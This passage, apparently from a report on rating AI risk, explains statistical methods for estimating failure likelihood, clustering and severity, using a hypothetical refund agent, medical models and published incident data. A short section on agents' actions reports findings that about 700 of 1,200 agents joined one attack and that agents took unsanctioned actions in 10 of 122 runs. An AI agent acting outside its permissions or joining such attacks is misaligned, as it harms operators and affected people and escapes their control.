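**A labelled sample** needs the fewest assumptions. Staff check a random selection of recent cases, and the result holds if they judge correctly and conditions stay the same for the period of the rating. The drawback is that precise estimates need many cases. With a true error rate of 5%, a sample of 400 gives a margin of about 2 percentage points, so it might not separate 3.1% from 4.9%. A sample of 2,000 narrows the margin to about 1 point. Dolin and colleagues recommend testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, separately from testing whether the inputs have shifted. They also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group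 of patients.

Staff can save effort by checking the inputs that a domain classifier rates as most typical of the new data. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, labeling between a thousandth and a hundredth of the total sample this way gave a good approximation of accuracy. These inputs show whether unfamiliar cases cause trouble, but because they are not chosen at random, their error rate could be far from the overall rate.

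**A stress test** measures errors on inputs chosen to resemble an expected shift. Unlike a labelled sample of the shifted inputs, it can be run before the shift, but its results apply only as far as the test inputs resemble the ones that arrive. Accuracy can fall a lot when inputs change. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites an analysis of a 2019 skin-image competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy across diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on more varied clinical images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which lost accuracy on outside data, nearly a quarter of them substantially. About a fifth did not get worse, so a new setting alone does not justify assuming a large decline.

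**Error estimates without labels** often start from a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, its answers with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. If such a model's average confidence is 95%, about 5% of its answers are wrong. But a shift can destroy the calibration. In the outbreak, the pneumonia model would still give flagged patients a 30% chance when the true figure was 67%.

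Disagreement between two models gives a safer but weaker estimate. If each case has one correct answer and the models disagree on 8% of cases, at least one model is wrong in each of those cases, so at least one must have an error rate of 4% or more. Agreement proves much less, because different models can make the same mistake.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used AI system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospitals switched off its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 hospitalization. Nurses had complained of too many alerts.

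Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' reports against the sepsis model's scores at 24 hospitals in four US health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They lined up the scores by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
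|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain the higher share, but total alerts also rose even though there were fewer patients. At the earlier rate, 6,634 patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day, less than half the actual number.

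Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their study does not show that the model failed. Some of the added alerts may have been correct, but even those could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals' procedures for responding to sepsis assume a bacterial infection. Staff did have more alerts to handle, which is a form of new load.

If an analyst had sorted patients into those with and without an alert, the PSI for this change would have been about 0.10, at the bottom of the "small change" band. The daily alert count was a much better warning, and it was available immediately, whereas properly checking accuracy would have required someone to establish which patients really had sepsis. The share of patients with alerts was 9% in the week of the first case, 11% a week later and 15% the week after, so a weekly count would have shown the trend before the share reached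 21%.

### Language models and agents

The medical models above choose from a few possible outputs, while a language model can produce almost any text. Dolin and colleagues exclude language models from their framework and list some added difficulties, including changes in prompts, answers that vary between runs, and outputs that later become inputs. An agent also receives inputs from its tools, and those inputs can shift while the customers' messages stay the same.

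These are illustrations for the refund agent:

| What changes | Example | Kind of shift | Would a monitor of customers' messages notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Customers begin to ask for exchanges | Covariate, if the right response to each request is unchanged | Yes, with enough cases |
| Users | More people make false claims, worded like earlier false claims | Label | Perhaps, if false claims differ from honest ones in wording |
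| Language | The retailer opens in Spain | Covariate, if the refund rules are the same | Yes, at once |
| Tools | The payment service starts to report queued payments as "accepted" | Concept | No |

*Evaluation Blindness*, a preprint by Bajaj (2026), examines failures that an operator's measurements do not reveal. Bajaj classifies 50 incidents, 36 of which outsiders can verify from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources. Of those 36, 53% were silent, meaning people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. Bajaj's category of model drift covers unannounced updates by the provider and changes in the inputs.

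The 53% is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. The incidents are not a random sample, and the remaining 14 include synthetic composites. One of the paper's three opening cases is the UK Post Office's Horizon system, which is accounting software from 1999, not a language model. The collection is more useful for its examples. In one kind of failure, a model searches an outdated index and gives people rules that no longer apply. This is a concept shift, because the question is the same but the correct answer has changed.

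Bajaj also summarizes a 2026 study by Pandey of seven ways that agents fail in use. No standard metric detected more than two of the seven. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5, a change that an operator watching only accuracy would have missed. Pandey helped label Bajaj's incidents, as Bajaj discloses, so the two works are not fully independent.

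A retailer could use a paired test to measure how its own agent copes with Spanish or a new payment service, which these findings cannot predict. It could give the agent the same 200 claims in English and in Spanish and compare the decisions. If 10 decisions were wrong in English and 30 in Spanish, the error rate would have risen from 5% to 15% on the same claims. To test a tool such as the payment service, the retailer could replay old conversations and change only the tool's replies. Real Spanish-speaking customers may differ in more than language, so the retailer would still need to check the results against live cases.

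### Rating when labels arrive late

If the retailer learns whether a refund was wrongful only after a 60-day audit, its latest error rate describes conditions two months ago. A lack of complaints in the meantime is weak evidence that conditions have not changed. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 adverse-event reports on 823 AI medical devices in the United States. It found that the reporting system's definition of "malfunction" does not fit covariate shift or concept drift, and that every report lacked the location of the event. A shift could therefore harm patients in one region without leaving a recognizable pattern in the database.

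As an illustration, the retailer could use this rule:

1. Record the last date for which the correct answers are complete, and treat the error rate as belonging to that period.
2. Compare later inputs with those from that period, in short and long windows. Include the replies from tools.
3. If there is no sign of a shift, keep the old error rate, provided the tests had enough cases to detect a shift that would matter and staff know of no change in what the inputs mean.
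4. If there is a shift and its kind is reasonably clear, estimate the new error rate with the method whose assumption fits, and check a small random sample of recent cases.
5. If the shift is plain but its effect is unknown, calculate a range and rate the hazard from the upper end until labels narrow it.

Suppose 90% of conversations resemble tested ones, which have an error rate of 3.1%, and 10% are of an unfamiliar kind. The familiar ones contribute 0.9 × 3.1% = 2.8 percentage points to the total error rate. The unfamiliar ones could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the total lies between 2.8% and 12.8%.

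An urgent check of just 60 random unfamiliar conversations can shrink that range. If none contains an error, the error rate across all unfamiliar conversations is probably below 5%, and the overall rate is probably below 3.3%. If six contain errors, the overall rate is probably between 3% and 5%. The retailer doesn't have to wait 60 days or label thousands of cases, because the uncertainty is concentrated in a tenth of the conversations. The calculation assumes that the familiar 90% still mean what they used to, so staff should check a few of those as well.

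The retailer should raise a rating in response to a shift alone, but lower it only after checking labels. Version B's calculated fall from 5.8% to 4.0% depends on each group's error rate, which nobody has measured since the shift. If staff cannot label the unfamiliar conversations quickly, the retailer can send all of those conversations to human reviewers and rate the agent on the rest. The reviewers would then handle an extra tenth of all conversations, so the retailer first has to check that they have the capacity.

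## Estimating the likelihood of failure and how long it stays raised

The retailer may know how its refund agent behaves when the payment service is slow, but it also has to estimate how likely a slow payment service is tomorrow. If *T* is a trigger and *F* a failure, the chance of failure during the period is:

P(F) = P(T) × P(F | T) + (1 − P(T)) × P(F | no T)

P(F | T) is a *conditional likelihood*, the chance of failure if the trigger occurs. The last term covers background failures, which happen without the trigger.

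Suppose the retailer counts a day as a failure if the agent pays more than 100 duplicate refunds. On the first day of a sale, the payment service has a 20% chance of slowing down. The chance of failure is 30% if the service slows down and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance of failure that day is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068, or about 7%. On an ordinary day, when the chance of a slowdown is 2%, the same agent has about a 1.6% chance of failure.

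Each part needs its own evidence:

| Part | Where the evidence comes from | Illustration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the trigger | Calendars, forecasts, suppliers' notices and logs | The payment service slowed on 4 of the last 20 sale days | The service may have changed since |
| Chance of failure given the trigger | Past days with the trigger, replays and stress tests | 3 of 10 replays of a slowdown produced over 100 duplicates | There are usually few cases |
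| Background chance | Logs of ordinary days | 3 of 300 ordinary days were failures | Some of those days may have had a trigger nobody noticed |

The conditional likelihood is usually the least certain part of the estimate. Three failures in ten replays are compatible with a true chance from 7% to 65%, which puts the total for the first day of the sale between 2% and 14%. Even if ten replays produced no failures, the conditional chance could plausibly be as high as 26%, and the total as high as 6%. These ranges assume that the replays are independent. Ten replays of the same recorded hour would provide much less information.

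The calculation is easy to update. If staff see the payment service slow down on the morning of the sale, the chance of the trigger becomes 100% and the estimate rises from 7% to about 30%, before any customer has received a duplicate refund. With several triggers, the retailer needs a term for each combination that could occur, because a slow payment service and a long review queue together may be far worse than either alone.

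### Safeguards that fail together

The conditional likelihood also depends on safeguards. Suppose a wrongful refund goes through only if an automated check and a human reviewer both miss it, and each misses 1% of wrongful refunds. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.01% of them (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). But both might rely on the same faulty order record, which would make them more likely to miss the same refunds.

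Reliability engineers often use the *beta-factor model* for common-cause failures like this. If each safeguard fails with probability *Q*, and a share β of its failures has a cause that disables both safeguards, then:

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With *Q* at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.11%. That is eleven times the figure for independent safeguards, although nine out of ten failures are still independent. Almost all of the 0.11% comes from the shared failures, which affects what is worth improving:

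| Arrangement | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Two safeguards, no shared failures | 0.010% |
| Two safeguards, 10% of failures shared | 0.108% |
| Three safeguards, 10% of failures shared by all three | 0.100% |
| Two safeguards, 5% of failures shared | 0.059% |
| Two safeguards that each fail half as often, 10% of failures shared | 0.052% |

Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would prevent few additional failures here. Halving the shared failures, for example by giving the reviewer a separate source of order data, would almost halve the total.

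β is hard to measure. In a test with 10,000 wrongful refunds, the retailer would expect each safeguard to miss 100, about 10 of them from the shared cause. With 500, it would expect only 0.5 shared misses, so the test would probably find none.

β can also rise under the conditions that make the safeguards necessary. In the San Francisco blackout, the same surge overloaded Waymo's remote assistance and the hotline for emergency services. If each of the retailer's safeguards missed 5% of wrongful refunds during the sale and half of those misses were shared, both would miss 2.6%, about 24 times the ordinary figure. A β measured on quiet days would therefore be misleading. The model is also crude, because a shared cause either disables every safeguard or has no effect. Real causes may disable two out of three.

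### Errors that different language models share

A retailer might use a second language model, from a different company, to check the first one's decisions. Several recent studies suggest that models from different companies are less independent than one might expect.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

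Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, so an inventory of suppliers would have listed them as separate.

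*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and also found that their errors were correlated, with an average correlation of 0.77. If the three models have errors of similar size, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77)). The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other forecasts, so the comparison is rough. Surprising events also raise the correlation, even when the models reason differently, because they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

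In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, since weaker models can outvote a strong one. Still, if 15 models were each right only 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 95% of the time.

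The retailer needs β, the share of the agent's mistakes that the checker approves, and none of these figures measures it. Kim and colleagues' 60% is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but a checker fails if it approves a wrongful refund for any reason. The retailer can measure β by giving the checker refunds that staff know to be wrong. If the agent is wrong on 5% of claims, uncaught mistakes affect 0.25% of all claims when the checker misses 5% of the agent's mistakes, and 2% when it misses 40%.

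Shared errors also matter between companies. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, only 0.3% would have got none (0.75²⁰). Each firm's rejection rate was the same in both cases, so no firm could have noticed the problem from its own records.

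### Failures that cause more failures

Shared causes explain why failures can coincide. A *self-exciting process*, also called a Hawkes process, is a model for failures that cause others. Reinhart (2017), in *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications*, gives the rate of events at time *t* as:

λ(t) = ν + Σ g(t − tᵢ)

Here ν is the *background rate*, the rate of events that no earlier event triggered. The *triggering function* g describes how much each earlier event, at time *t*ᵢ, adds to the rate and how that increase fades.

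Suppose a fleet has a background rate of 0.1 failures a day. Each failure raises the rate by 0.25 a day, and this increase decays exponentially with a time constant of two days. Right after a failure, the rate is 0.35 a day. If no more failures occur, it falls to 0.19 after two days and 0.12 after five.

The total area under the triggering function is the *branching ratio* n, the average number of further failures that each failure directly triggers. In this example it is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. A background failure triggers n others on average, those trigger n² more, and so on. If n is below 1, the mean cluster size is therefore 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n). The long-run failure rate is the background rate times the mean cluster size, which is 0.2 a day here.

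| Branching ratio | Mean cluster size | Standard deviation | Clusters with only one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |

The mean cluster size doubles as the branching ratio n rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so a small error in n produces a large error in the forecast. The spread in cluster sizes matters even more to a response team. When n is 0.9, the most common outcome after a background failure is no further failures, yet clusters of 50 are quite possible. When n is above 1, a cluster can keep growing until something outside the process stops it, as in a self-sustaining overload.

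Failures can appear self-exciting when they only share a hidden cause. If a stalled robotaxi blocks the one behind it, towing the first car prevents the second failure, but towing it doesn't help the second car if both stalled because of the same faulty update. The first failure is a reason to raise the rating in either case.

These explanations are hard to separate even with good data. Göttlich and Schillinger (2024), in *Data-inspired modeling of accidents in traffic flow networks using the Hawkes process*, studied about 30,000 road accidents in part of southern England in 2018. If accidents happened independently at a constant rate, the gaps between them would follow an exponential distribution. There were more gaps of up to six minutes than the best exponential fit predicted, and fewer of around 20 minutes. They take this as a sign of self-excitation, but rush hours would also produce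 many short gaps. Other analyses they cite attribute only 6% to 10% of accidents to self-excitation. In the long run that share equals the branching ratio, so clusters would average at most about 1.1 accidents.

Brisley, Ross and colleagues (2023) handle the problem better in *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes*, which models violent incidents at a psychiatric hospital. Their background rate varies by hour of the day, so a busy afternoon does not automatically count as contagion. An incident in one ward can raise the rate in others, and incidents that set off an alarm have a separate effect because people hear the alarm throughout the hospital. The model predicted incidents better than the alternatives they tried.

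An AI operator could use the same structure, with deployments in place of wards and public disclosures in place of alarms. It should also watch for rounded incident times, a problem that Brisley and colleagues describe. Staff in their study wrote down times by hand, mostly rounding to five minutes, and about 11% of incidents shared a five-minute slot with another. A standard Hawkes model assumes that no two events happen at the same moment, so Brisley and colleagues used a version that counts events per interval.

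### How quickly the likelihood falls

After a burst of failures, an operator has to decide when to lower the rating. Earthquake forecasters face a similar decision about aftershocks. The Omori-Utsu law, named after two Japanese seismologists, gives the rate of aftershocks *t* days after a main earthquake as:

K/(t + c)^p

*K* scales the number of aftershocks, *c* keeps the rate finite at the start, and *p* sets how steeply the rate falls. In the alternative below, an exponential decline, the rate falls by the same percentage every day. The first curve has *K* = 10, *c* = 1 day and *p* = 1. The second also starts at 10 failures a day and has a time constant of 2.3 days.

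| Days after the first failure | Omori-Utsu rate per day | Exponential rate per day | Omori-Utsu total so far | Exponential total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 14 | 17 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 23 | 23 |
| 11 | 0.8 | under 0.1 | 25 | 23 |
| 30 | 0.3 | almost 0 | 34 | 23 |
| 99 | 0.1 | almost 0 | 46 | 23 |

Both curves predict about 23 failures in the first nine days. If the retailer keeps its rating raised until the failure rate falls to 0.1 a day, it will wait 11 days under the exponential curve and 99 days under the Omori-Utsu curve. The choice of curve affects safety as well as cost, because the Omori-Utsu curve predicts another 23 failures between day 9 and day 99, while the exponential curve predicts less than one.

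The next week of data can help distinguish the two curves. Between day 9 and day 16, the expected number of failures is about 5.3 on the Omori-Utsu curve and 0.4 on the exponential one. A week without failures would have a 0.5% chance under Omori-Utsu and a 64% chance under the exponential, so it would strongly favour the exponential curve's faster decline. For a burst one-tenth as large, the chances would be 59% and 96%, so a quiet week would be only weak evidence. Small bursts are probably more common, so operators will often have to choose a curve without much evidence. A quiet week is also evidence only if the system was running normally, because developers sometimes pause systems after an incident.

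There seems to be no evidence that AI failures follow the Omori-Utsu law. One reason to doubt that they do is that engineers can fix a software bug but can't remove the stress in a geological fault. Even so, a repair may take effect gradually. Anthropic's routing fix, for example, took 12 days to reach all of its own service.

The retailer could reasonably keep the rating raised until it has confirmed a repair on every copy or seen enough normal operation to rule out the slower curve. If the cause is unknown, the slower curve is the safer assumption. A permanently raised rating would be useless, though, so the retailer should also set a date to review that assumption.

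### Clustering in service outages

The best public data on whether AI failures cluster concern outages. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the status reports of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. ChatGPT had an incident every 4.0 days on average, but the median gap was 2.0 days. Claude's figures were 4.8 and 1.7 days. If incidents occurred independently at a constant rate, the medians would be about 69% of the means, or 2.8 and 3.3 days. All eight services have medians below 69% of their means, so they have many short gaps and a few long ones.

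The share of incidents that began within a day of the previous one gives the same impression. The last column follows from each service's mean gap:

| Provider | Observed share within a day | Expected share if independent at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 18% |
| Character.AI | 20% | 11% |

Incidents therefore cluster, partly because the underlying rate varies. OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays than at weekends, and incidents at all three providers peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time. The weekly cycle cannot explain the whole effect, because even if every Anthropic incident had fallen on a weekday, the expected share within a day would be only about 21%.

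Slower changes could account for much of the rest. Months with many OpenAI incidents tended to follow one another, and the availability of Anthropic's services declined after April 2024, possibly because of new products and rising demand. A provider might also post two notices about one fault, or announce a fix that fails the next day. Chu and colleagues' data come from the companies' own reports, which rarely give root causes, so they cannot show whether one incident triggered the next. An operator can use the data to justify raising the estimated likelihood of failure for a day or two after an outage, but not to choose a branching ratio.

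Outages also coincide across services from the same provider. Claude had an outage on 96% of the days when Anthropic's API had one. OpenAI's services overlapped less, with the API having an outage on 49% of the days when ChatGPT had one. These figures are two years old, but Notebookcheck (2026) describes simultaneous errors in several Claude models in late August 2026, so shared failures still happen.

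Chu and colleagues found no correlation between providers' outages and suggest using one provider as a backup for another. In their data, however, ChatGPT had outages on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days (24%), compared with 11% of all days. This is only weak evidence of a link, because seven days is a small number and both services fail more on weekdays. A backup from another provider still seems much safer than a second service from the same one.

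Evidence from Microsoft suggests that wide clusters are uncommon. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyzes 156 serious incidents in the company's language-model service from April to June 2025, nearly two a day. About 96% affected a single endpoint, an address through which customers reach a model. The researchers attribute this to effective containment. But one endpoint may serve many customers, so an incident that affects only one can still stop hundreds of refund agents. When an incident had several causes, staff recorded the one that appeared first in its summary, which could hide a cause common to several incidents.

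All of this concerns whether a service works at all. About 60% of the incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' study were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the models, and many of those were timeouts. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), which also covers Microsoft, identifies infrastructure as the main cause. The two studies classify causes differently, and neither measures whether a working model makes bad decisions in bursts. The retailer can use outage data to estimate how often its agent will be unavailable, but it needs its own audits to learn whether wrongful refunds cluster.

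### False clusters in incident databases

Public incident databases include harmful decisions as well as outages, but counting their reports can suggest clusters of failures that never happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, often has several reports about one event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,805 reports of 815 incidents, an average of nearly five per incident. In one incident, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers received treatment, and according to another, 24 went to hospital. An analyst who counted reports would mistake this one accident for a cluster of robot accidents.

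Automatic grouping of news articles can still count one incident more than once. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may record a second incident if a newspaper covers a lawsuit months after the original harm (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). It also picks up articles about general trends. For US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

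Even a clean count of failures depends on how many people use AI and how likely they are to report a failure. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot, but they show how the number of failures can rise while the failure rate falls.

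Databases can also hide real clusters. Editors of the AI Incident Database sometimes put several related events under one title, so removing duplicates too eagerly could turn a burst of 20 failures into one incident. Annual totals can hide clusters as well, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a spike that reversed within the year.

An analyst looking for clusters should date each failure by when it happened, not when an article about it appeared. The analyst should merge reports of the same failure but keep separate failures with the same cause apart, noting the cause. The analyst can then divide the counts by the amount of use and compare the gaps between failures with those a changing background rate would produce. Public databases rarely contain enough detail for this, but an operator's own logs often do.

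### Clustering in agents' actions

Two findings from 2026 concern what agents do when the service is working. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined one attack. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

If those 19 actions had fallen on the runs at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one, so the actions were more concentrated than expected by chance. The attack METR describes counts as a single cluster however many agents took part, and one cluster is not enough to estimate how often such attacks happen. Neither finding gives a failure rate for agents in ordinary use, but both suggest that after one agent acts outside its permissions, its operator should raise the estimated chance that it will do so again and that other agents in the same conditions will too.

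## Rating the size of a failure

An agent that acts outside its permissions may delete a test file or lock a hospital out of its records, so a rating needs an estimate of size as well as likelihood. Avalanche services can rate size on one scale because avalanches do damage mainly by force, but AI failures do several kinds of damage that no single unit can measure.

### What size can measure

Two hypothetical failures of the refund agent each affect 400 customers. In one, the agent pays them twice. In the other, it emails a file of their home addresses to a stranger.

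| Measure | Duplicate refunds | Leaked addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | None | None directly, though a stalker could use an address |
| Money | $40,000 | $5,000 in staff time and letters |
| People affected | 400 customers, none of whom loses money | 400 customers |
| Duration | An afternoon, then two weeks of corrections | A second to send, and years of possible misuse |
| Spread | One retailer's accounts | Anyone who obtains the file |
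| Reversibility | The retailer can recover most of the money | Nobody can recall the file |

The duplicate refunds cost eight times as much as the leak, but most customers would probably think the leak was worse. An analyst who records only an overall category has already decided which failure is worse, and a reader with other priorities cannot reassess it. Separate ratings also show which remedy would help. Faster detection would reduce the number of duplicate refunds, but it would come too late to stop the leak.

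An operator can rate reversibility before anything goes wrong. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, sorts an agent's actions into four classes: no external effect, automatically reversible, reversible only with effort or compensation, and irreversible. Looking up an order belongs to the first class, issuing a refund to the third, and sending an email to the last.

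### Published severity scales

One of the most detailed AI scales comes from an expert survey. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The full table from MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, covers ten types of harm. These are three of them:

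| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
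| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

Level 4 for physical harm is wide enough to include both the loss of one airliner and the destruction of a city. The dollar amount per death also differs between levels. If "casualties" means deaths, level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, while level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues accept that the entries on a level may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, now on level 5, might belong beside 100 million deaths.

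A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because the team raised the threshold for the catastrophic level from $10 billion to $100 billion without raising the top of level 4. A pilot with six experts had shown that $10 billion was too low, since estimates of current damage already exceed it.

The scale takes its types of harm from *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a paper by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That paper left severity and spread to future versions. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a severity scale based on CSET's types to let a language model classify reported incidents, and the survey team adapted that work. The thresholds therefore rest mostly on judgment. They were meant to rate worldwide harm over five years, so many single deployments would never rate above level 2.

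The survey did not establish that raters agree on severity. Saeri and colleagues set a consensus threshold for other questions but not for that one, and the experts differed most on how much probability to give to catastrophe. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small direct test of agreement. Two reviewers independently read reports of ten incidents and rated each for ten types of harm. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That level is conventionally called "fair". Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. The reviewers also knew what had happened, whereas someone who rates a failure in advance has to imagine it, so agreement could well be lower.

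Other scales set quite different thresholds for "severe". *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) adopts a verbal scale from a NIST guide to risk assessment for information systems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares legal thresholds, including those in California's SB 53, which covers frontier AI developers, and DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance.

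| Scale or law | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech's level 4 | Mass casualties | From $100 million |
| Barrett and colleagues' "high" | Loss of life, or life-threatening injuries | "Major" loss, with no figure |
| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people | Over $1 billion in property damage |
| DORA | Over 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected | Over €100,000 |

Barrett and colleagues would rate a failure that killed ten people and cost $5 million "high", and MIT FutureTech would rate it level 3, but it would fall below both SB 53 thresholds. DORA also has thresholds for duration (24 hours) and spread (two EU member states), so it comes closest to rating each measure separately.

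Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, take the opposite approach and combine everything into one score. They sort more than 1,200 reported incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. They score each group by multiplying likelihood by impact, adjust the score for context, governance, technical exposure, deployment and remaining risk, and then run it through simulations. The result could help a company rank its problems, but a reader can't recover the size of a failure from the final score alone. The paper doesn't list a test of agreement between raters among its contributions.

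### When small harms add up

MIT FutureTech told its experts that if several types of harm were possible, they should use the highest level among them. Gomez and colleagues found a weakness in this kind of rule when they tried an escalation procedure on ten incidents. The scale had no way to add across types of harm. Two of the incidents, a wave of sexualized deepfakes from the chatbot Grok and psychological harm to chatbot users, reached level 3 for several types at once but level 4 for none, although regulators had treated both as severe.

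The rating also depends on whether it covers one failure or the whole cluster. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image at level 2 or 3 and the whole wave at level 4 or 5. The higher rating seems to be their judgment, since the written descriptions did not yield a 4. DORA requires financial firms to combine related incidents with the same root cause, and an AI operator could do the same. If a faulty policy page leads to 400 wrongful refunds of $200, the operator would record $200 per failure and $80,000 for the cluster.

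Some harm has no clear beginning. Job losses from automation, for example, accumulate over thousands of separate decisions, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* misses them because it scores one incident at a time. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerated rate for such harm and responding when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally.

### Expected loss and its three factors

Srivastava connects likelihood to size with an identity for one kind of failure in one use of a system:

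E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

*F* is a failure, *H* is harm that follows despite the controls, and *S* is the severity of that harm. The last factor is therefore the mean severity when a failure causes harm. All three factors are defined for a particular configuration of the system.

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers, and each use is one batch of payments. At the end of the quarter, invoices arrive in a new format. The agent makes more mistakes, tired reviewers catch fewer of them, and the invoices are larger than usual.

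| | Ordinary day | After the trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 0.02 | 0.2 | × 10 |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | 0.1 | 0.4 | × 4 |
| Mean loss when it does | $50,000 | $100,000 | × 2 |
| Expected loss per use | $100 | $8,000 | × 80 |

Only the third factor measures size. Harm has become 40 times more likely and twice as large, but a reader can't work that out from the $8,000 alone. All three factors also have to describe the same conditions. If the company updated the failure rate but kept its quiet-day figures for the reviewers and the losses, it would get 0.2 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $1,000, an eighth of the right answer.

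Mean severity can rise when a system becomes safer. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, a new limit check reduces the chance that a failure causes harm from 80% to 1%. Mean severity rises from 60 to 70 units because the few harms that get past the check are the larger ones. With the failure rate unchanged at 4%, expected loss falls from 1.92 to 0.028 units. Someone who tracked only mean severity would conclude that the check had made the system less safe.

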